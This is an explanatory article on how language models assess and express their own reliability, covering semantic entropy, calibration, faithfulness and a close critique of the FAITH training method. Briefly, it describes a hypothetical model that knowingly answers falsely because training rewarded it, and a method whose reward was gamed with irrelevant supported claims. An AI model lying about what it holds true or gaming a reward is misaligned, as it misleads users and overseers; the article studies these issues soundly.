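# Teaching language models to describe their own reliability and honesty in words instead of numbers

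## What does it mean for a language model to know how reliable it is?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. It can answer factual questions fluently, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones. In a typical example from *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model gives a wrong answer without hedging and, when asked about its confidence, replies that it is "100% confident".

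Researchers have therefore looked for signals of how far a reader can trust a particular answer. Such a signal is a *self-assessment*, whether the model reads it, states it or holds it internally. Most self-assessments are *confidence scores*, single numbers that usually stand for the probability that the answer is correct. A newer line of work uses *semantic self-assessments*, which describe reliability in words. These can be a label such as "has the knowledge but does not answer consistently", a hedging phrase, or a sentence of explanation.

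A language model "knows" how reliable it is, as the word is used here, to the extent that some quantity tends to be higher on the questions it gets right. Researchers can compute this quantity from the model, or the model can write it out. This definition does not imply that the model is aware.

### One question, six answers

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia in six fresh conversations and gets these replies: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT", "Sydney", "It's Sydney".

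The replies differ because the software picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities the model computes for every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often.

The simplest measurement uses these token probabilities directly. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

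$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

If a model gives "It's" a probability of 0.3 as an opening and then gives "Canberra" 0.7, the probability of "It's Canberra" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Most of the remaining probability reflects uncertainty about phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", where the only uncertainty is about wording, which doesn't matter to the user. Length also distorts the figure, since every extra token shrinks the product. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for this, but assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

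Another approach ignores the token probabilities and counts how often the sampled answers agree, either with the right answer or with each other. The share of samples that match the right answer is called the *consistency score*, and it can be computed only if that answer is already known. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six samples per question to compute it, and on the Australian example the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. Without the right answer, one can only check whether the samples agree with each other, which they may do even when the model is wrong. If all six replies were "Sydney", they would agree perfectly, but their consistency score would be zero.

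*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures agreement without a reference answer. Their procedure samples several answers and then sorts them into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes that judgement; when the researchers labelled 300 generations by hand, it proved right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. The last step adds up the probability in each cluster *c* and computes the entropy over clusters:

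$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also use a discrete variant that takes the share of samples in a cluster as its probability. With four answers meaning Canberra and two meaning Sydney, this gives

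$$-\left(\tfrac{4}{6}\ln\tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6}\ln\tfrac{2}{6}\right) \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Six answers with the same meaning have an entropy over meanings of −1 · ln 1 = 0, however much their wording varies. Entropy over exact strings would be ln 6, about 1.79, for any six differently worded answers, even if all six meant Canberra.

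The clustering step takes some judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, about when a television service launched, their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and so reported uncertainty where there was little. A more serious limitation is that the method misses mistakes that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time, because consistent answers have low entropy even when they are wrong. The method targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on the next.

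### Asking the model for its own verdict

Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, offered "True" and "False" as lettered options, and read off the probability the model assigned to "True", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the models gave values near 50% for typical answers, which is not very useful. The results improved considerably when the prompt contained twenty worked examples, and again when it also listed five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison, although this list helped less with long answers such as computer code.

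The same team trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, recorded the share that was correct, and trained an extra output layer on the model to predict that share. They named the prediction P(IK), for "I know". They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this version when early experiments showed no major gain on unfamiliar tasks. The output layer did well on new trivia questions and much worse on some other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues also concede that a model could score well by learning which questions are hard for anyone, without learning anything about itself.

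Such signals are often evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported average AUROCs of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over token sequences across 30 combinations of task and model. This ranking may not hold for current models, because the models tested were from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters, and P(True) appeared to improve with size. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods on four models and found that none was consistently best.

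### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it agrees with the actual rate of correct answers. Of all the answers that carry a score of 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

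$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the sum for 100 invented answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
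| **ECE** | | | | | **0.090** |

This model is overconfident at high confidence levels and underconfident at low ones. The result depends somewhat on where the bins fall, as *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Figures from papers with different binning are therefore not strictly comparable.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its scores can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is called *discrimination*, and the AUROC measures it. In a simulation in the same paper, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% with a well-calibrated score that had an AUROC of 0.71 required withholding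 52% of the correct answers.

### Faithful calibration

Calibration compares confidence with the world. *Faithful calibration* compares the wording of an answer with the model's own distribution over answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for a response containing *n* claims as

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

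The decisiveness of a claim, dec(*A*), is the probability a reader would give it judging by the wording alone. *Verbal uncertainty* is 1 − dec(*A*). The model's intrinsic confidence, conf(*A*), is estimated by sampling 20 further answers and taking the share that do not contradict the claim. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is 1 − conf(*A*). Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence in Canberra is 0.67. A flat "It's Canberra" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.67 for faithfulness. "Probably Canberra", if readers take that to mean about 0.7, scores 0.97.

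A model can meet this standard and still be poorly calibrated. Yona and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels. It repeats the falsehood without hedging in every sample, so it is perfectly faithful, but enough confident wrong answers like this would badly hurt its calibration. Adding "I'm really not sure" would improve its calibration but misrepresent its confidence.

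The model that always states 60% confidence can also be calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose its samples agree completely on half the questions, giving an intrinsic confidence of 1, and its intrinsic confidence on the other half is only 0.2. If 60% of its answers are right, the model is calibrated, but every statement is 0.4 away from its intrinsic confidence, so its faithfulness is 0.6.

If a model's intrinsic confidence is nearly always high and its answers always sound confident, its average on this score is misleadingly high. The 2024 paper therefore also averages the score within bands of intrinsic confidence and weights each band equally, which gives a model that answers everything decisively a score of 0.5. *MetaFaith* (2025), which studies the same question, reports both ECE and the faithfulness score because neither can replace the other.

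Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal because it depends only on the model's internal state and does not require separating truth from error. That seems right, but intrinsic confidence is still an estimate that changes with the sampling method. For example, the same model's answers will agree more often at a lower temperature.

### Factuality, honesty and trustworthiness

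*Factuality* is whether what the model says is true, and *honesty* is whether what it says matches what it holds to be true. An honest statement can therefore be false if the model is mistaken, and a dishonest one can happen to be true.

In the first case, nothing in the model favours Canberra, and it answers "Sydney". This is a sincere error, false but honest. In the second, the model's internal state favours Canberra, but it answers "Sydney" because its training rewarded that answer. This is a lie, so it is dishonest as well as false. The text is the same in both cases, and if the model gives that answer every time, the sampling statistics are too, with a semantic entropy of zero. Telling the cases apart requires evidence about what the model holds to be true, which tests for lying are meant to provide. A model could also be factual but dishonest, if its internal state favoured Sydney and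 it said "Canberra" to mislead.

Li and colleagues define dishonesty more broadly. They count a model as honest only if it has both self-knowledge (it recognises what it does and does not know) and self-expression (it conveys its knowledge faithfully), and they list confidently presenting wrong answers as a dishonest behaviour. By that definition, a sincere error may also be dishonest. The narrower definition is more useful for judging self-assessments because it distinguishes a model that is mistaken from one that misreports.

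*Trustworthiness* means that a user has good grounds to rely on the answer. Honesty alone is not enough, because a sincere error misleads as effectively as a lie. Perfect factuality does not seem necessary either. Yona and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not because the doctor knows everything. FAITH uses the terms differently, with "trustworthiness" referring to whether the model has the knowledge and "honestness" to how it answers. *Reliability* is closer to a track record. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define it as the capacity to perform the intended function accurately, consistently and robustly.

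### The gap between knowing and telling

Four of the six answers about Australia were right, so the model apparently has the information, yet a third of its users would read "Sydney". Dong and colleagues call this disconnect the *know–tell gap* and give it as the reason for their method. Li and colleagues describe it as models that "know" an answer internally but fail to "say" it. A correct sample shows that the model can produce the answer, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model knows it, because a model guessing between two famous cities would also be right about half the time.

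Where the gap is real, a model can give better answers without learning new facts. A developer can make a model more factual by adding knowledge or by getting more correct answers out of the knowledge it already has. Self-assessment can help with the second. If a signal separates questions the model knows the answer to but answers inconsistently from questions it has no answer to, training can reward committing to the supported answer in the first case and hedging, declining or searching in the second. This doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong, as with the six replies of "Sydney". Yona and colleagues (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will fix them.

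They also doubt that the signals are accurate enough to eliminate errors in general. They estimate that the number of correct answers withheld becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, while published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Others expect better readings of a model's internals to raise AUROC to about 0.95.

The evidence so far supports caution. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods for improving factuality, including FAITH, on the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested them on a common benchmark. Apart from two results on long answers, none improved significantly on the base model. Only some of the five use self-assessment, so the results don't settle whether self-assessment can help, but they do show that a plausible mechanism is not enough to make a method work.

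### Where a self-assessment can sit

An outside procedure can compute a model's self-assessment and put it in the prompt with the question. FAITH works this way, using a separate model to predict the self-assessment, which avoids drawing six samples for every new question. The self-assessment can be accurate even if the model that reads it has no ability to assess itself.

A model can express its confidence within its answer, as "I think", "80% sure" or a longer explanation. It generates these words by the same process as the rest of its output, so Wang and Zhang warn that they may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's actual state.

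This knowledge can also be in the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. Researchers read these with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations. The output layer for P(IK) was similar, except that the team trained the whole model along with it. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which the providers of many commercial models do not give.

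The three can disagree. A prompt can describe the model as inconsistent on a question while the model answers it without hedging, and a probe may indicate something different from both.

### How training changes a model's behaviour

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further on example inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting its parameters to make those outputs more probable. Teaching a model to hedge this way requires a dataset of suitably hedged answers. Yona and colleagues (2026) see a paradox in this, because the right hedge depends on what that particular model currently knows, while the dataset stays fixed. If the target answer is "I don't know" but the model does know, the training teaches it to say something false about what it knows.

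A *reward model* is a second model that scores an answer to a question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to score from people's preferences between answers. In work on factuality, it can learn from automatic checks against reference answers, and FAITH's version also takes account of the description in the prompt. The reward only approximates the goal, so training can raise the reward without serving the goal. Amatya and colleagues found this with FactGRPO, a method whose reward counted any claim supported by evidence, even if it was irrelevant. In 36% of the biographies it produced, some of the supported claims had nothing to do with the prompt.

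*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses such scores. The model in training, known as the policy π, generates answers; the reward model scores them; and PPO shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones in small steps. Language-model training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one that came out of SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

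Here *r* is the reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' output distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This kind of reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earned the most reward, which distorts the quantities that a self-assessment draws on. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models were badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations, but they cautioned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

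## How does the FAITH method turn measured uncertainty into a description?

Dong and colleagues designed FAITH to tell a language model, in words, how well it can answer a particular question. They sample six answers to each training question, measure how many are right and how much they agree, and convert the two measurements into one of four phrases, such as "Have knowledge but not honesty". They add the phrase to the prompt with the question, both when training the model and when using it.

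FAITH builds on two earlier methods. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback sorted questions by what the model knows, but used the result only to decide which answers to reward. UAlign put a self-assessment into the prompt, but wrote it as numbers.

### Knowledge states before FAITH

In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) distinguish four states based on whether a model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is honest about that.

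| State | Has the knowledge? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Gives the right answer |
| 2 | Yes | Fails to give it |
| 3 | No | Admits that it does not know |
| 4 | No | Makes up an answer |

FAITH classifies States 2 and 4 as hallucination. The paper suggests that State 2 can arise from the way the software picks tokens, an early mistake that leads to others, or flaws in the model's training.

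They then tested whether the internal activations of five chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, carry information about what the models know. GPT-3.5 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and each model answered every question five times. The team labelled a question "Known" if all five answers were correct and "Unknown" if all five were wrong. A simple probe predicted the label from the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, with over 85% accuracy in most set-ups. Questions with mixed results got neither label, so this figure excludes the inconsistent cases that make up the know–tell gap.

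Their training method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, turns such labels into preferences. A tool called DreamCatcher scores each sampled answer by combining the probe's output with measures of how similar the answer is to the reference answer and to the other samples. It sorts the questions into Known, Unknown and Mixed, and a reward model learns a ranking for each group. A factual answer ranks above an expression of uncertainty for Known questions, and an expression of uncertainty ranks above a made-up answer for Unknown ones. Mixed questions use all three, with the factual answer first and the made-up answer last. PPO then trains the model on this reward. Four of the five models scored higher afterwards on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

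DreamCatcher agreed with a human annotator on 81% of 200 entries, but its categories partly depend on its scoring rule. It counts an answer as correct if the answer's score is above the median, so about half of the answers are "correct" however much the model knows. The share of Known questions was between 45% and 52% for all five models.

FAITH never includes the knowledge state in the prompt, whereas Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, put the self-assessment there. They sample ten answers per question, compute the consistency score (which they call confidence) and the semantic entropy, and add both numbers as text after the question. Dong and colleagues quote an entry in which the question "Who starred in an officer and a gentleman" comes with "Conf: 0.833" and "Entro: -0."

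Xue and colleagues use entropy as well as confidence because the confidence score alone can mislead. The right answer may appear in only 40% of the samples and still be the most common one, if the wrong answers are scattered. High entropy alongside a confidence of 0.4 suggests that no single wrong answer appears nearly as often as the right one, so the low confidence may not be a reason to refuse.

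Two estimators learn to predict these numbers from the question alone. A reward model learns to predict whether an answer is correct from the question, the answer and both numbers. PPO then trains the answering model with the predicted numbers in its prompt. If every sample for a question was wrong, Xue and colleagues replace the reference answer with "Sorry, I don't know," because fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already learned makes it more likely to make things up.

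Dong and colleagues object that raw numbers mean little to a language model. They keep both measurements and replace the numbers with words.

### From six answers to a label

FAITH's training questions come from the public collections TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and NQ-Open (queries typed into Google). The model, either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, answers each question six times at a temperature of 0.2, each time with a different worked example in the prompt.

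To compute the consistency score, a program counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. If the reference answer is "Canberra", then "Canberra, in the ACT" counts as correct, but so does "Sydney or Canberra". Xue and colleagues had chosen the same test after comparing four tests on 20 answers that exact matching had misjudged. The chosen test misjudged only two of them. But exact matching errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, so this comparison shows little about how often the looser test accepts wrong ones.

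The other measurement is semantic entropy, and FAITH's rule uses only whether it is zero. The paper's formula adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster. Taken literally, this formula would rarely give exactly zero, even if all six answers had the same meaning, because their probabilities need not add up to 1. The rule therefore needs a version of the formula that rescales the probabilities or counts answers, as UAlign's does. This fits Dong and colleagues' explanation that the entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one cluster.

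With *C* for the consistency score and *SE* for semantic entropy, the rule is

$$
\text{state}(x)=\begin{cases}
\text{Have knowledge and honesty} & \text{if } C(x)>0 \text{ and } SE(x)=0\\
\text{Have knowledge but not honesty} & \text{if } C(x)>0 \text{ and } SE(x)\neq 0\\
\text{Not have knowledge but honesty} & \text{if } C(x)=0 \text{ and } SE(x)=0\\
\text{Not have knowledge and not honesty} & \text{otherwise}
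\end{cases}
$$

Here are four invented sets of answers to the question about the capital of Australia. The last column gives the shorter names from the same paper's overview figure.

| Six answers | *C* | *SE* | State in the rule | Name in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra × 6 | 1 | 0 | Have knowledge and honesty | Known and Honest |
| Canberra × 4, Sydney × 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Have knowledge but not honesty | Known and not Honest |
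| Sydney × 6 | 0 | 0 | Not have knowledge but honesty | Unknown and Honest |
| Sydney × 3, Melbourne × 2, Perth × 1 | 0 | 1.01 | Not have knowledge and not honesty | Unknown and not Honest |

The paper does not make clear which wording the model is given. A sample data entry in the figure has a third version, "have knowledge and honest", and the printed prompt templates have only a placeholder for the phrase. This omission matters because the method relies on the phrase's meaning, and "Not have knowledge but honesty" is odd English that may not have the same effect as "Unknown and Honest".

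Dong and colleagues take their four quadrants from Liang and colleagues but change the meaning of one. In Liang and colleagues' State 3, the model lacks the knowledge and admits it. In FAITH, the corresponding label goes to any question on which the six answers agree and none is right. The label applies whether the model wrongly answers "Sydney" six times or says "I don't know" six times. "Honest" here means only that the answers agree, which is quite different from the word's usual sense.

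The two measurements can also conflict. If six answers all mean the same thing, they should all be right or all be wrong. But in the UAlign entry that Dong and colleagues quote, a confidence of 0.833 means that five answers out of six were right, and the entropy is apparently zero, since entropy cannot be negative. Presumably the string test rejected one answer that the clustering step accepted as equivalent. FAITH's rule would label this question "Known and Honest", which seems fair, but a similar disagreement could also produce a wrong label. (A score of 0.833 cannot come from ten samples. Dong and colleagues state that UAlign used six, although Xue and colleagues report ten.)

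### Does one correct answer show that the model knows?

Under FAITH's rule, one correct answer out of six is enough for "Known". To justify this, Dong and colleagues assume that a model with the relevant knowledge answers correctly at least half the time. The probability that such a model misses six times in a row is at most 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Six misses are therefore good evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the model does not know the answer. Five misses would also meet this standard, at 3.1%.

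The argument depends on the assumed success rate of 0.5, and it covers only the case where all six answers are wrong. The rule also labels a question "Known" if at least one answer is correct. If the model's true success rate on a question is *p* and the samples are independent, the probability of that label is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶.

| True success rate | Probability of six misses | Probability of "Known" |
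|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten has almost an even chance of getting the label "Known". Guessing could produce that success rate on a question with few plausible answers, such as the year of a recent event. A model with a success rate of 0.3 gets the label "Unknown" 12% of the time, even though it is right far more often than random guessing would be on most trivia questions.

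Taking more samples does not fix this. Going from six samples to twelve raises the probability of "Known" at a success rate of 0.1 from 47% to 72%, because there are more chances to get a correct answer. It also raises the probability of "not Honest" for a model that is right 95% of the time from about 26% to 46%, because a single wrong answer is enough for that label. The label therefore depends on the number of samples as well as on the model.

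Other researchers use different criteria for what a model knows. Liang and colleagues call a question Known only if all five answers are correct, a standard that a model with a success rate of 0.5 meets only 3% of the time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, use two adjustable thresholds. If the share of correct answers reaches the upper threshold, they treat the model as knowing the answer. If the share is below the lower one, they treat the model as not knowing and train it to say "I don't know". In between, they treat the model as having the knowledge without being sure of it, and train it towards its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. With thresholds of this kind, one lucky answer in ten need not count as knowledge. But choosing the thresholds is still a judgement, and a model that counts as knowing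 a fact under one of these rules may not under another.

The calculation also treats the six answers as independent tests of the model's knowledge, but samples drawn at a temperature of 0.2 are not independent in this sense. At this setting, the software raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the model gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, all six samples would miss Canberra only 4.7% of the time. At 0.2, the probability of Canberra falls to 0.4⁵ / (0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵), or about 0.12, and all six samples miss it 48% of the time. The model would then get "Unknown" even though it only slightly prefers the wrong answer. In such a case, six misses provide little more evidence than one. The different worked examples add some variety, but they may also change the success rate from prompt to prompt,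 and the calculation assumes a fixed rate.

This low temperature also reduces lucky hits, so the errors in the table are probably less common in practice for low-probability answers. But it does so by making the label depend mostly on the model's most probable answer, so the samples reveal less of the hidden knowledge that the method aims to bring out.

### How the label enters training and use

Once each training question has a label, Dong and colleagues fine-tune the model. The prompt contains the question and its label, in a field headed "Self-Eval", and the target output is the reference answer. They then train a reward model to score answers and use PPO to train the fine-tuned model on those scores, with the label still in the prompt.

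Another model, the *estimator*, learns to predict which of the four labels a question would get, using only the question. The estimator is necessary because computing the consistency score requires a reference answer, which a user's question doesn't include. It also avoids the need for sampling.

Dong and colleagues also tested labels computed from fresh samples instead of the estimator's predictions, and these gave slightly better results in most cases. But computing these labels required comparing the samples with the reference answers to the test questions. A "Known" label therefore guarantees that at least one sample matched the right answer, which is information that no deployed system could have. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the estimator's errors worsen the results, but developers could not use this form of sampling in place of the estimator.

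The estimator can learn which kinds of question the original model tends to get right, but it passes on a single label without a measure of confidence. If it predicts "Known and Honest" for a question the model cannot answer, the prompt contains a false description that isn't marked as doubtful. The paper evaluates the estimator by the final answers and does not report how often its labels are correct. Dong and colleagues suggest that a lighter estimator could read the model's internal representations instead, as Liang and colleagues' probe does.

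In the last step, a Wikipedia search retrieves the three passages closest to the question. Another fine-tuned model then reads the question, the label, the first answer and the passages, and writes a final answer. When the question was which Bond film had a title song by Rita Coolidge, the first answer was "North by Northwest", and this model corrected it to "Octopussy" using a passage about the soundtrack. When the question was which grand slam Pete Sampras did not win in the 20th century, it changed a correct "French Open" to "Wimbledon", because the passages described a match he had lost there. On SciQ, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

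FAITH applies this step to every question. Liang and colleagues had suggested using the knowledge state to decide when to search, so that a model looks things up only when it lacks the knowledge. If the label was right, this might prevent errors like the one about Sampras. It would also save computation, since a complete FAITH answer takes three model runs, one each for the estimator, the answering model and the retrieval model.

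### The reward

Dong and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including UAlign, for rewarding only correctness. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores the model's uncertainty, they argue, and may encourage guessing. Their own reward for an answer *y* to a question with label *s* has two parts:

$$r(y,s) = c(y) + u(s)$$

Here *c*(*y*) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *u*(*s*) depends on the label alone.

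| Label | *u*(*s*) | Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and Honest | +2 | 2 | 3 |
| Known and not Honest | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown and Honest | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unknown and not Honest | −2 | −2 | −1 |

A wrong answer to a "Known and Honest" question gets a higher reward than a correct answer to an "Unknown" one. This doesn't affect the best policy, because the model only chooses between answers to the same question, which share a label, and under every label a correct answer gets exactly 1 more than a wrong one. The labels were also fixed before PPO began, so the model can't get a higher *u*(*s*) by answering more consistently.

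It follows that *u*(*s*) drops out of the optimisation. With *D* for the drift penalty and β for its weight, PPO's objective for a given question and label can be rewritten:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[c(y)+u(s)\bigr] - \beta D(\pi) \;=\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;+\; u(s) \;-\; \beta D(\pi)$$

The two sides are equal because the probabilities π(*y*) add up to 1. The term *u*(*s*) is now a constant, so adding it does not change where the maximum lies. This holds even though one network answers all the questions, because the sum of the constants over all questions is also a constant.

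With the usual form of the penalty, the KL divergence from a reference model, the optimum has a known formula in which the cancellation is visible:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(c(y)+u(s))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{(c(y')+u(s))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{c(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{c(y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 2/3 and "Sydney" with probability 1/3, and β is 1. The optimal probability of "Canberra" is (2/3)*e* / ((2/3)*e* + 1/3), or about 0.84, whether *u*(*s*) is +2 or −2. Dong and colleagues reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which gives a different optimum, but that one doesn't depend on *u*(*s*) either.

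The reward also encourages guessing as much as the binary reward it replaces. "I don't know" does not match the reference answer, so it gets no more reward than a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than a refusal, even under the label "Unknown and not Honest". To discourage guessing, the reward would have to depend on the answer and the label together, for example by favoring a refusal when the label is "Unknown". The rankings in Liang and colleagues' method do this.

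The formula could still affect training in practice, because PPO uses the reward model's predictions instead of the formula itself, and these predictions need not be an exact sum of two parts. The paper's notation indicates that the reward model learns from the six sampled answers to each question. If so, every example labelled "Unknown" contains a wrong answer, because a question gets that label only when all its sampled answers are wrong, and nearly every "Known and Honest" example contains a correct one. Only "Known and not Honest" questions supply both correct and wrong answers, so in the other three states the reward model can predict the reward from the label alone.

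FAITH's reward model may therefore learn to tell right answers from wrong ones mainly on "Known and not Honest" questions, and give nearly flat scores elsewhere. PPO would then concentrate on the questions where the model has the answer but gives it inconsistently. That might be good, given the aim of closing the know–tell gap, but it would result from how the examples are distributed and wouldn't require the values from +2 to −2. UAlign's reward model can use the same shortcut, because a confidence of 0 or 1 reveals whether every sample was wrong or right. This may partly explain why Xue and colleagues found that its accuracy improved mainly when it received the confidence score.

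The term *u*(*s*) can still affect training through the way PPO handles rewards. PPO usually compares each reward with an estimate of the average reward for that prompt, and makes the answer more or less likely depending on the difference. Once the estimate accounts for the label, *u*(*s*) cancels here as well. Until then, nearly every answer to a "Known and Honest" question scores above the estimate, and nearly every answer to an "Unknown" question scores below it. The resulting changes average out over many samples, but a training run has a limited number, so the extra term can add noise. If the software rescales rewards by their overall spread, the gap of up to four points between labels widens that spread and shrinks the one point for correctness. This has much the same effect as a stronger penalty for drift.

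Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their reward uses heuristic rules and has no rigorous theoretical guarantees. They report larger gains from PPO with this reward than UAlign gets with its binary reward, but the two methods also use different descriptions in the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect.

### Reference answers to questions the model cannot answer

Dong and colleagues say they want models to answer more of the questions they know and refuse more of those they do not. But the training they describe contains no refusals, so it has no equivalent of UAlign's "Sorry, I don't know." The target output is the reference answer for all four labels, both in fine-tuning and for the retrieval model.

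If no sample was right for a question, the prompt describes the model as lacking the knowledge, but the target is still the correct answer. The data therefore contain no example in which "Unknown" leads to a different kind of response from "Known". A model trained this way could learn to ignore the label or to treat it as a hint about how hard the question is, but nothing in the data would teach it to connect "Unknown" with caution. It would also learn to state facts that it could not produce before, a practice that Xue and colleagues avoid because they fear it encourages made-up answers.

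The effect of UAlign's substitution is less clear. In their algorithm listing, Xue and colleagues first train the two estimators and the reward model, then use PPO to update the answering model. The listing has no separate step for fine-tuning the answering model on the replaced answers. The reward model is trained on sampled answers and whether each was correct, so it is not obvious that it would favour a refusal.

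### Labels that go out of date

FAITH's labels describe the model before training. Fine-tuning and PPO then change the model, but the labels stay the same, and the estimator learns to predict them. When a user asks a question, the "Self-Eval" field therefore contains a prediction about an earlier version of the model than the one that answers.

This problem gets worse as the training works better. For example, a question might be labelled "Known and not Honest" because four of six answers were "Canberra". If training succeeds, the model says "Canberra" every time and the label is wrong. Some "Unknown" labels may be out of date even before PPO begins. Fine-tuning takes the model through the training questions three times with the reference answers as targets, so the model may well have memorised some of those answers by the time PPO presents the same questions, still labelled "Unknown".

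UAlign's estimators also stay fixed during PPO. Xue and colleagues argue that the penalty for drift keeps the trained model close to the original. As evidence, they compare Llama 3's confidence scores on 9,960 TriviaQA questions before and after training. The number of questions scoring below 0.25 fell from 2,404 to 2,116, and the number scoring 0.75 or more rose from 4,261 to 4,469.

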